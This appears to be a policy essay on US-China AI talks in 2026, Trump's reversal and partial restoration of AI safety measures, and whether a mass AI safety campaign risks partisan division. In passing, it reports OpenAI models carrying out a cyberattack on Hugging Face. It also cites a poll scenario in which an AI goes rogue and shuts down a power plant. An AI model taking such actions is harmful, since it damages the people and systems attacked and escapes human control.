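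Congress has been voting on measures to make things harder for China, and most voters support such measures too. Politico asked a different question, whether Americans should accept a sacrifice themselves. The Senate would probably also divide over a bill to slow down American companies, so we shouldn't conclude that politicians are more united about China than voters are.

The usual trade-off also doesn't quite match what campaigners for an international agreement propose. Politico and Change Research asked about safety rules that might let China move ahead, while an agreement would aim to slow both countries. Whether an agreement would win over the 42 percent of MAGA voters who chose speed depends on whether they believed China would comply.

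### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The September meeting produced the clearer text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and a statement from China's State Council both announced, in nearly the same words, that the countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents.

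*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both statements, which differ slightly. The American version promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese version "in November 2026". Trump had renamed AI "super intelligence", so the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China kept "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese text does not support this. The name itself hardly matters, but two governments that give different accounts of something so simple could also disagree about what counts as an incident.

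In the Chinese account of the talks, Xi asked for more than a dialogue. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi said AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. Xi also said they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other", which reads as a request that Trump give up chip controls, the AI policy on which Republicans and Democrats in Congress agree most.

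The presidents met again on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The next day, Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. In its account of the meeting, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

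Voice of America reported that the military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government had explained how it would work. A "major" action could mean a nuclear launch or a drone strike, and a human could be involved by choosing every target or by pressing a button once. Unless the two sides settle such questions, neither could show that the other had violated the agreement.

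Still, the idea has now survived one change of party in the White House. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, a Republican president said he had reached a broader understanding on the same principle. This is a mildly encouraging sign that one party can keep the other's promises on AI. But this promise is easy to keep, because generals in both countries have their own reasons to avoid letting a machine start a war.

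Under the definitions used so far, the September steps are political commitments at most, and the November understanding is weaker because it rests on what officials said afterward. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had tariffs and a trade truce to settle.

### Would a hawk's signature help?

If hawks find it easier than doves to win approval for restraint, Trump might look like the ideal president to sign an AI agreement with China. He has promised American dominance in AI, and few people think he favors too much regulation. Many Republican voters would probably take his word that a deal was safe. In the experiment on South Korea, a promise from Trump made Republicans more willing to defend an ally. MAGA voters, who split evenly between safety and speed, are the most likely to follow him.

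In September, Republican senators could easily support both the Trump-Xi summit and American leadership in AI, because nothing Trump had agreed to would make the country lose its lead. Daines welcomed the summit. According to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026), he praised Trump and Xi for working together constructively, called the relationship "too big to fail", and said it was very important that the United States "continue to lead" in AI.

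Some Democratic criticism was hawkish. Ron Wyden of Oregon accused Trump of weakening national security and "giving away the store to China" in return for small promises on farm goods and critical minerals. Jeff Merkley, also of Oregon, criticized Republicans for blocking a resolution against China's intimidation of its critics abroad. Neither complaint was about AI safety. On that issue, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues had asked Trump for more than he obtained. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their letter, sent just before the summit, which supported the talks and called for a formal agreement with human control over autonomous systems and technical means of checking that both sides complied.

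The letter suggests that Trump would have Democratic votes for a serious agreement, as Republican presidents usually did for arms treaties. A Democratic president could count on far fewer Republican votes for the same agreement, and to that extent the hawk's advantage applies to AI.

Wyden's complaint points to a weakness in the comparison, however. In 2026 Trump was negotiating over AI, soybeans, rare earths, tariffs and oil shipments in the same meetings with the same person. A senator could reasonably wonder whether Trump had accepted a weak AI agreement to get a good trade deal. A hawk's signature usually reassures senators that China is likely to comply, but Trump's would not reassure a senator who wondered that. His decision to sell China H200 chips has already made some legislators doubt his claim to be a hawk.

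A more basic problem is that a hawk may not want the deal. Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as unrelated to the contest for AI supremacy, which he expected to continue. So far Trump has agreed to things that do not affect the race, and his reputation has not been tested on anything that would slow it.

### Compete first, or agree first?

People who put competition first have a serious case. American safety rules do not bind Chinese laboratories, so if a Chinese company builds the most powerful system, its safeguards will be whatever Beijing requires. Only a country that is well ahead can spend a few months on testing without losing its lead. A large lead also gives a country something to offer in a negotiation, so on this view chip controls make an agreement more likely. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its missiles when the United States was building more of its own, and China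 has little reason to bargain over a race it expects to win.

Others argue from the same facts that rivalry makes agreement impossible. If winning decides everything, as Trump suggested, no responsible government can accept a limit that might make it lose. Each new chip restriction also pushes China to build its own supply, which removes American leverage. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips. And politicians who tell voters for years that China can't be trusted will struggle to justify an agreement with it.

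An invented example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose each country can either race to build the most powerful AI or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing is worth nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and if both hold back, each gets 6. If at least one country races, there is a chance c of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
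|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 6 | 0 |
| Country races | 10 × (1 - c) | 5 × (1 - c) |

If c is 20 percent, a country gets 8 by racing against a rival that holds back, which is more than the 6 it would get by also holding back, so both will be tempted to cheat. That temptation goes away only when c is above 40 percent. Even then, each country must be fairly sure that the other will hold back. At c = 50 percent, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will do the same is above about 71 percent.

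But if inspectors caught a cheater at once, the rival would start racing too, and the cheater would get the value of a two-country race instead of an easy win. At c = 20 percent, that value is 4, less than the 6 from complying, so an agreement could hold even between governments that thought a catastrophe unlikely. The senators' request for technical verification therefore matters more than the friendliness of the two presidents.

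But the result depends on how much the governments value winning. If they value it at 15 instead of 10, a government that cheats and is caught immediately still gets 6, at least as much as it would get by complying, so inspections no longer deter cheating. Talk of a race that decides everything can have this effect if leaders believe it.

The example also shows a problem with competing first. Suppose winning is worth 10 again and c is 20 percent, but the United States is so far ahead that it would win a race 80 percent of the time. Racing is then worth 6.4 to the United States and 1.6 to China. China would be eager for an agreement on equal terms, and the United States would turn it down. The country with the most power to get an agreement has the least reason to want one, unless its leaders take the chance of catastrophe more seriously. If c is 30 percent, racing with the same lead is worth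 only 5.6 to the United States, and it would do better to sign.

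## Why did the United States retreat from AI safety commitments in 2025 without a divided public?

Between January and July 2025, Donald Trump's administration revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, refused to sign an international statement, renamed the government's AI Safety Institute and published a plan for winning the AI race. Democratic and Republican voters were about equally worried about AI at the time. The administration could make these changes without pressure from voters because Biden's policies rested on executive orders, voluntary agreements and non-binding declarations. In 2026 Trump restored a small part of what he had dropped, mainly after security officials became alarmed by a model that was unusually good at hacking.

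### What the administration reversed

| Step in 2025 | Earlier commitment | Legal form | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: Biden's order revoked | Companies report large training runs and safety tests | Executive order based on an existing law | The duty to report |
| February: Paris statement refused | American support for joint statements at AI summits | Non-binding declaration | A signature, but no existing promise |
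| June: AI Safety Institute renamed | Government testing and joint work with foreign institutes | Government office and voluntary agreements | Much of the cooperative role abroad, while testing continued |
| July: AI Action Plan | None in particular | Policy document | Nothing directly |

The January 2025 revocation of *EO 14110*, Biden's October 2023 executive order, did the most damage. Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report their training plans for their most powerful models, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that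 gives presidents some power over industry for national defense. The requirement did not let the government block a release. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a detailed rule for regular reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it between an order on federal workers' vaccinations and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump later counted 78 Biden orders and memoranda on that list (White House, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Three days after the revocation, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of "America's global AI dominance" (White House, *Removing Barriers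 to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

In February, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Jacobson and colleagues treat American statements at the summit as one sign of a shift in AI policy, which they think has become more partisan. But Britain also refused under a Labour government, which complained that the text was vague about global governance and didn't address national security enough. The statement hardly dealt with catastrophic risk, so refusing to sign it changed little of substance. But the American refusal showed other governments that Washington's attitude had changed in the 15 months since Biden's administration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

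The AI Safety Institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons," a list that leaves out loss of control. It would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Seven months earlier, the institute had hosted the first meeting of an international network for joint work on AI safety.

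Commentators disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission had survived under the new name thanks to bipartisan support. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness.

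MacKenzie was mostly right about testing. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the center renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, made under Biden, to fit the new administration's priorities. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards so testers could see what a model was capable of.

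The voluntary agreements therefore continued after the change of party, while the legal duty to report ended. The companies and the agency both found the testing useful, and no candidate had promised to end it, but a company can stop cooperating at any time.

The AI Action Plan followed on July 23. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a program of deregulation, faster permits, government purchasing and export policy. Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) called the plan "centered on beating China." The plan still included safety work, recommending research on understanding and controlling AI systems and government testing of advanced models for national security risks.

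### Most voters had not asked for this

When Trump revoked Biden's order, the most recent evidence suggested that Republicans worried about AI at least as much as Democrats did. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues found in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict regulation. Party made no significant difference once they adjusted for ideology, age and other characteristics. Because that adjustment removes much of what separates the parties, the 12-point gap describes their difference better, but most Republicans still wanted strict regulation.

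Officials reversed US policy on AI safety in 2025 when voters had hardly split by party over it, so a reversal doesn't require the voter split that people worry a mass campaign would cause. A change of president was enough, given that advisers and donors favored the reversal and the commitments were easy to drop. A split could still do harm by making safety rules harder to restore. Trump brought some back in 2026, which might be more difficult for a president whose own voters opposed them.

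Trump could also ignore his voters' views on AI because few of them were likely to base their vote on the issue. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) offers some evidence from a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes limits on state AI laws. The survey randomly varied a candidate's party and position on AI. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about a candidate who wanted to limit state AI laws. Republicans in the six states surveyed in more depth were more hostile, especially in Michigan and Louisiana. People are bad at predicting what would change their vote, so these answers probably exaggerate the penalty, if anything.

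### The Senate vote on state AI laws

Congress resisted when Republican leaders tried to stop states from making their own AI rules, most clearly when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Under the Senate's version, a state that passed such a law would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Eichen and colleagues note that 17 Republican governors publicly opposed the moratorium, as did state legislators and attorneys general of both parties.

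Fewer senators disliked the moratorium than the lopsided vote suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, and then abandoned the deal. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was certain to fail. Governors also had a reason to object that was unrelated to AI risk, since they rarely like Congress taking away their powers. Still, a Republican Senate dropped a measure that AI investors and the White House wanted.

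Republican leaders tried again later in the year and failed. Trump then signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). According to Toscano and Stone, he used it to ask two presidential advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress. He also directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the states' rules were much harder for Trump to remove than Biden's order had been.

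### Biden's name, industry allies or China?

Hostility to Biden's policy probably best explains why Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. Trump had promised to cancel it at a rally in December 2023, and Republicans repeated the promise in their 2024 platform, accusing Biden of imposing left-wing ideas on the technology. The revocation order begins with complaints about diversity programs, open borders and "climate extremism," and mentions AI only in its list of revoked orders. Almost a year after the revocation, Trump was still describing Biden's order as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry."

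The Trump administration renegotiated Biden's testing agreements instead of canceling them and left most of his chip restrictions on China in place, so a simple wish to undo Biden's work can't explain all its choices. Trump's officials seem to have objected to Biden's order more because it symbolized liberal regulation than because it involved the government examining AI models.

Industry allies had plenty of influence over policy after the revocation. The January 23 order made the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, one of three officials in charge of reviewing Biden's policies and writing the Action Plan. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering," as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. But the evidence that industry influenced the revocation itself is only circumstantial, and Trump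 promised it months before Sacks, Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz publicly backed him.

Competition with China probably did more to justify and prolong the retreat than to start it. It is the reason Trump has most often given for avoiding regulation, but neither January order mentions China. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that shook American stock markets came out on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, too late to have caused the revocation. Biden also wanted to stay ahead of China, but he required safety reports as well as restricting chip sales. By July 2025, the rivalry was in the title of the Trump administration's plan, "Winning the AI Race."

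### An order canceled and then signed

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software flaws. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this caused alarm in Washington and Silicon Valley. Officials began drafting an order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

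Trump's advisers disagreed about how far to go in regulating AI. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter from Humans First, a conservative campaign group, that called for the government to test and approve powerful models before release.

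Trump was due to sign the order on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it began, with some executives already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, reportedly warned Trump that voluntary review would become licensing in practice. He also feared that a later administration could make the review mandatory.

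This is unusually direct evidence that a few industry figures could stop a policy, although much of it comes from anonymous officials. Trump was already inclined to agree with them; one source told Axios that he "just hates regulation." They also did not speak for the whole industry, as Kahn reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the review.

Trump signed a revised order 12 days later. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Wiles revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. They cut the review period from 90 days to 30 and changed little else. Executives at several of the largest AI companies had told officials that the White House could not put off an order forever, and Trump decided that enough of the industry now supported the revised version.

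The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that it doesn't compel companies to share any information.

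Trump's order goes further than Biden's by inviting companies to hand over their models before release, whereas Biden's required only information. But Biden's reports were compulsory, and they covered biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself as well as hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that the two orders set similar tasks but that the focus shifted from safety, such as making AI follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that the pre-release review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

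CIO Dive called Trump's AI executive order a "striking about-face" and reported that Democrats quickly said his team had previously rejected some of its main provisions. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quotes Bernie Sanders as saying that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans." It also reports the opposite complaint from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, that officials could use an open-ended order to control much more than security.

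The government had no licensing law, but ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by disabling them for everyone (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government did not publish its order. The ban was temporary. Biden's reporting rule and this ban both relied on existing laws, although NPR had written that any regulation of AI would have to come from Congress. Presidents can use such laws to act quickly, and they or their successors can stop just as quickly.

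The June order also affected diplomacy. WIRED reported that Bessent had been waiting for the administration to settle its domestic policy before exploring a similar framework with China. The AI talks between Trump and Xi Jinping that fall therefore came after security officials had prevailed over some of Trump's best-known technology allies on domestic policy.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in an essay calling for slower AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and asked for the government's help with international coordination. Trump answered two days later that efforts to limit AI were part of a "SICK conspiracy" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails,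 says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). The same day, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*).

On September 29, Trump announced that he and the heads of leading AI companies had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). The accord was voluntary, and the executives who met him included Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). In early October he set up a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence.

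By early November, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). His tone had changed a good deal since September, but none of these steps gave AI companies a new legal duty.

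### What changed Trump's mind?

Security advice best explains the June order. Mythos came first, and the officials who rescued the order were worried about cyberattacks on banks, power grids and other critical infrastructure. The order's contents also fit this explanation, because its review covers only hacking and leaves out voters' worries about jobs and children.

Public opinion hardly changed in the 12 days between Trump's refusal to sign in May and his signing in June, so it can't explain the reversal. The shorter review period and the companies' consent explain it much better. Public pressure may still have kept the subject on the agenda. Axios described Trump as caught between light regulation and growing hostility to AI within his own party, and a chief of staff must consider elections as well as cyberattacks. But the letter that Bannon and the other loyalists sent days before the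 planned signing did not prevent the cancellation, and Trump never adopted the mandatory testing it asked for.

The causes of the change in the fall are harder to separate. The Hugging Face attack was not enough by itself, since Trump was still dismissing guardrails two months later. Warnings from company leaders, a surge of public attention and the approach of the midterm elections then came within a few weeks of each other. A voluntary accord let Trump respond to worried voters before the election without regulating anyone, so public pressure could explain the change. But the accord also suited companies that wanted to look responsible and avoid binding rules, so it would have been attractive even if voters had been indifferent.

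## Is a mass campaign worth the risk of partisan division?

A mass campaign is worth the risk if it raises the chance of an AI agreement by a larger factor than it lowers the agreement's chance of lasting. Nobody has measured either effect, which is partly why people who want the same treaty disagree about whether to campaign for it this way. In experiments, warnings of human extinction have been less effective than other AI warnings at getting people to act. The most effective warning in a British trial was about harm to the environment, which Democrats worry about more than Republicans do, so using it in a campaign could add to the partisan divide.

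### Why some insiders oppose a movement

In a September 2025 essay, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argued that AI safety already had latent public support and "high expert-level credibility", and that building a movement would endanger both. Leicht thinks senators took the opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws seriously because it looked spontaneous. If donors worried about AI risk had organized it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. The same suspicion would then fall on people who had not been paid. Opponents already make this charge. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" fueled by "unaccountable dark money."

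Leicht also doubts that a movement could keep demanding the right policies. Large movements need a demand that stays the same for years, but the useful AI policies change with the technology. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see how many people were dying. Extinction risk has no comparable death count, so members can't easily tell whether a new demand is progress or a betrayal.

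Leicht expects a movement in this position to drift toward older and more popular causes. A London march planned for December 5, 2026 suggests what such a campaign might look like. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright, data centers and harm to women and trans people among its reasons to march, but not extinction. That list fits the group's aim of challenging technology companies' control of AI, but an American campaign with the same list would include several issues that already divide the parties. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that allies from the wider anti-AI movement could bring "a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation."

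Some people accept that AI safety is political, since it involves regulating rich companies and signing treaties, but want its advocates to stay silent on unrelated issues such as housing or immigration. They argue that each unrelated opinion gives somebody a new reason to stop listening. They mainly fear that once one party adopts the cause, the other will block it.

Partisan issues don't always end in deadlock, though. Guns divide the parties sharply, yet 15 Republican senators helped pass a modest gun law in June 2022. Two months later Democrats passed the country's largest climate law with no Republican votes. Republicans cut back much of it in 2025, also with no votes from the other party. So Congress can still pass small compromises on partisan issues, or large laws that the other party may cut back when it wins power. Neither route helps much with a treaty, which needs two thirds of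 the Senate.

Violence is another danger. On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had warned that opponents would blame a movement's worst moments on every group that works on AI safety. Research on other movements suggests that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly separate, but Leicht doubts the public would see them that way when the same donors fund both. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, gave Transformer an example of radicals helping. The climate group Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but it drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes.

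Leicht would still give the public some role, but he would rather support narrow groups with their own members and grievances, such as artists worried about copyright. He cites Encode as an example to follow, a youth organization that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Such groups can support safety rules when their interests overlap, and a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest.

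### Why others want voters involved

Alex McCoy runs outreach to the left at Humans First, the group behind the letter that Steve Bannon and other Trump loyalists signed in May. McCoy told Transformer that persuasion will never match the industry's money and influence "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." McCoy thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers will attract hundreds of people, but a protest about extinction won't. McCoy sees these issues as symptoms of a few unaccountable people gaining enormous power, which also worries AI safety advocates.

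*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) argues that elites and institutions usually decide issues that few voters care about, and that the technology industry then tends to get its way. Donald Trump easily dropped Joe Biden's AI policies in 2025, which supports part of this argument. But Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing models supports the insiders' case, because security officials, rather than protesters, got him to sign it.

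John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination." He imagines a family in Ohio with a father uneasy about AI at work, a teenager who talks to a chatbot and a data center going up behind the local school. He would talk to the family about all three. His record also illustrates Leicht's point about ammunition. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he talked about burning down AI laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

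Groups that have never focused on extinction reach a similar conclusion. A speaker in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* wants people to see AI as something that affects their "material lives," not as an abstract technology. Many people already see it that way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, counts more than 800 community groups organizing against data centers in 49 US states. No AI safety organization has a comparable local network.

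However, Transformer's article argues for a broad movement mainly as a way for customers, workers, investors and voters to put pressure on companies directly. It presents an international pause as relatively unattainable. Partisan division would do much less damage to that plan, because a boycott or strike doesn't need the next president's approval and a state law needs only one legislature. The same campaign is riskier for people who want a binding agreement with China.

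### Will the parties divide whatever campaigners do?

Some campaigners think they can no longer choose whether AI stays a quiet issue or becomes a public one. McCoy expects Congress to act on AI one way or another, and expects the organized groups that take part to shape the result. The essay on extinction messages warns that stepping back "just cedes the pen" to an industry that already spends heavily on politics.

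The 2026 elections gave this view considerable support, since candidates and industry groups sent voters partisan cues about AI without prompting from a mass safety movement. If the parties are going to divide anyway, a campaign risks less than its critics suppose, and staying quiet only gives up influence over what the parties divide about.

But people can divide over one part of an issue and agree on another. In September 2026, Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the speed of AI development but placed about the same importance on the government's duty to keep AI under human control. A movement that combined the two subjects could spread the division over speed to human control. The argument that partisan sorting is inevitable is therefore a better reason to campaign carefully than to stop worrying about division.

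Other skeptics think people blame polarization for too much of what went wrong with climate policy. They argue that most countries have broad agreement on climate change, that practical obstacles mattered more than party politics, and that Americans generalize from their own unusual case. They overstate the agreement, but the Nordic carbon taxes did survive growing division among voters.

Cheap solar panels and batteries also helped climate policy, because companies bought them whatever their governments thought about warming. AI safety may not get similar help. If someone invents a cheap way to make AI safe that also makes it more useful, companies will adopt it without a treaty, and polarization will matter less. If safety remains expensive, governments will have to impose it, and a party that opposes it could do more harm than climate opponents have done. The comparison with climate is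 closest in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

### Which warnings make people act?

Social Change Lab ran the most relevant experiment in March 2026. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are apparently relative to the top message, which is set at 100, so 14 does not mean that only 14 percent would act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

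Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. People were also more willing to act on harms that were already happening, and on harms to others for whom they felt responsible. But anger needs a target, and in the United States the easiest one is often the other party. The trial was British, so it can't show whether the same messages would work equally well on Democrats and Republicans. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab's funding request on Manifund, had proposed experiments in both countries. It also warned that messages that work in a controlled test may fail in a real campaign.

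The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, tested messages on 1,063 people. Trippenbach and colleagues report that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people and that existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest existential risk ranked last because people push away thoughts of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the message test doesn't show which is right.

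Other evidence is more favorable to the extinction message. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 percent, and people who knew least about the subject tended to change their estimates most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and people who start at 50 percent are already far more worried than most. The essay on extinction messages cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

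These studies don't contradict the two message tests, because believing a warning is different from acting on it. Timing may also matter, since both tests took place before sign-ups surged at PauseAI's British branch in September 2026. By then, hacking by AI agents and warnings in the news had made the danger current rather than abstract, and Social Change Lab's results suggest that an effective message needs a current danger.

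*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners pick up on campaigners' embarrassment, so a speaker who treats extinction as an obvious, serious threat will do better than one who apologizes for mentioning it. The essay relies mostly on personal experience. Written message tests can't measure a speaker's confidence, so they can't test this claim.

Survey answers can also mislead campaigners. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions worked better when the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested five messages on about 3,500 British adults. Three made people more willing to act, but only one, which gave examples of successful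 protests, changed what they did. It raised clicks on a petition or a tool for contacting members of Parliament by 2 percentage points. In the same research, 73 percent of people thought protest rarely or never made a difference. AI campaigners may gain more by showing that they can win than by describing the danger more vividly.

An American campaign's message also has to appeal to voters in both parties. Environmental harm and job losses worry Democrats more than Republicans, so warnings about children look like a better choice. Those warnings did well in Seismic's test. Toscano and Stone also found, in their survey for the Institute for Family Studies, that about 80 percent of Americans wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. Both Trump voters and Harris voters were more likely to support a candidate who supported this.

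Toscano and Stone also asked voters when companies should face major fines. Seventy percent said a company should be fined if its AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent said the same if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant. People who find extinction too remote may still respond to loss of control when campaigners describe a specific accident and blame a company for it.

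A campaign about children could still lead to a law that covers only chatbots. The essay on extinction messages answers that narrow campaigns can lead to broad rules, and gives the example of Britain's Online Safety Act, which anger over a British teenager's death helped bring about. Rules that protect children might require testing and incident reports, which an agreement on advanced AI would also need. The essay calls this the least proven part of its argument. Britain's act regulates online services, and a parent who supports it has not agreed to limits on training powerful models, let alone inspections by a foreign government.

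### When would a campaign come out ahead?

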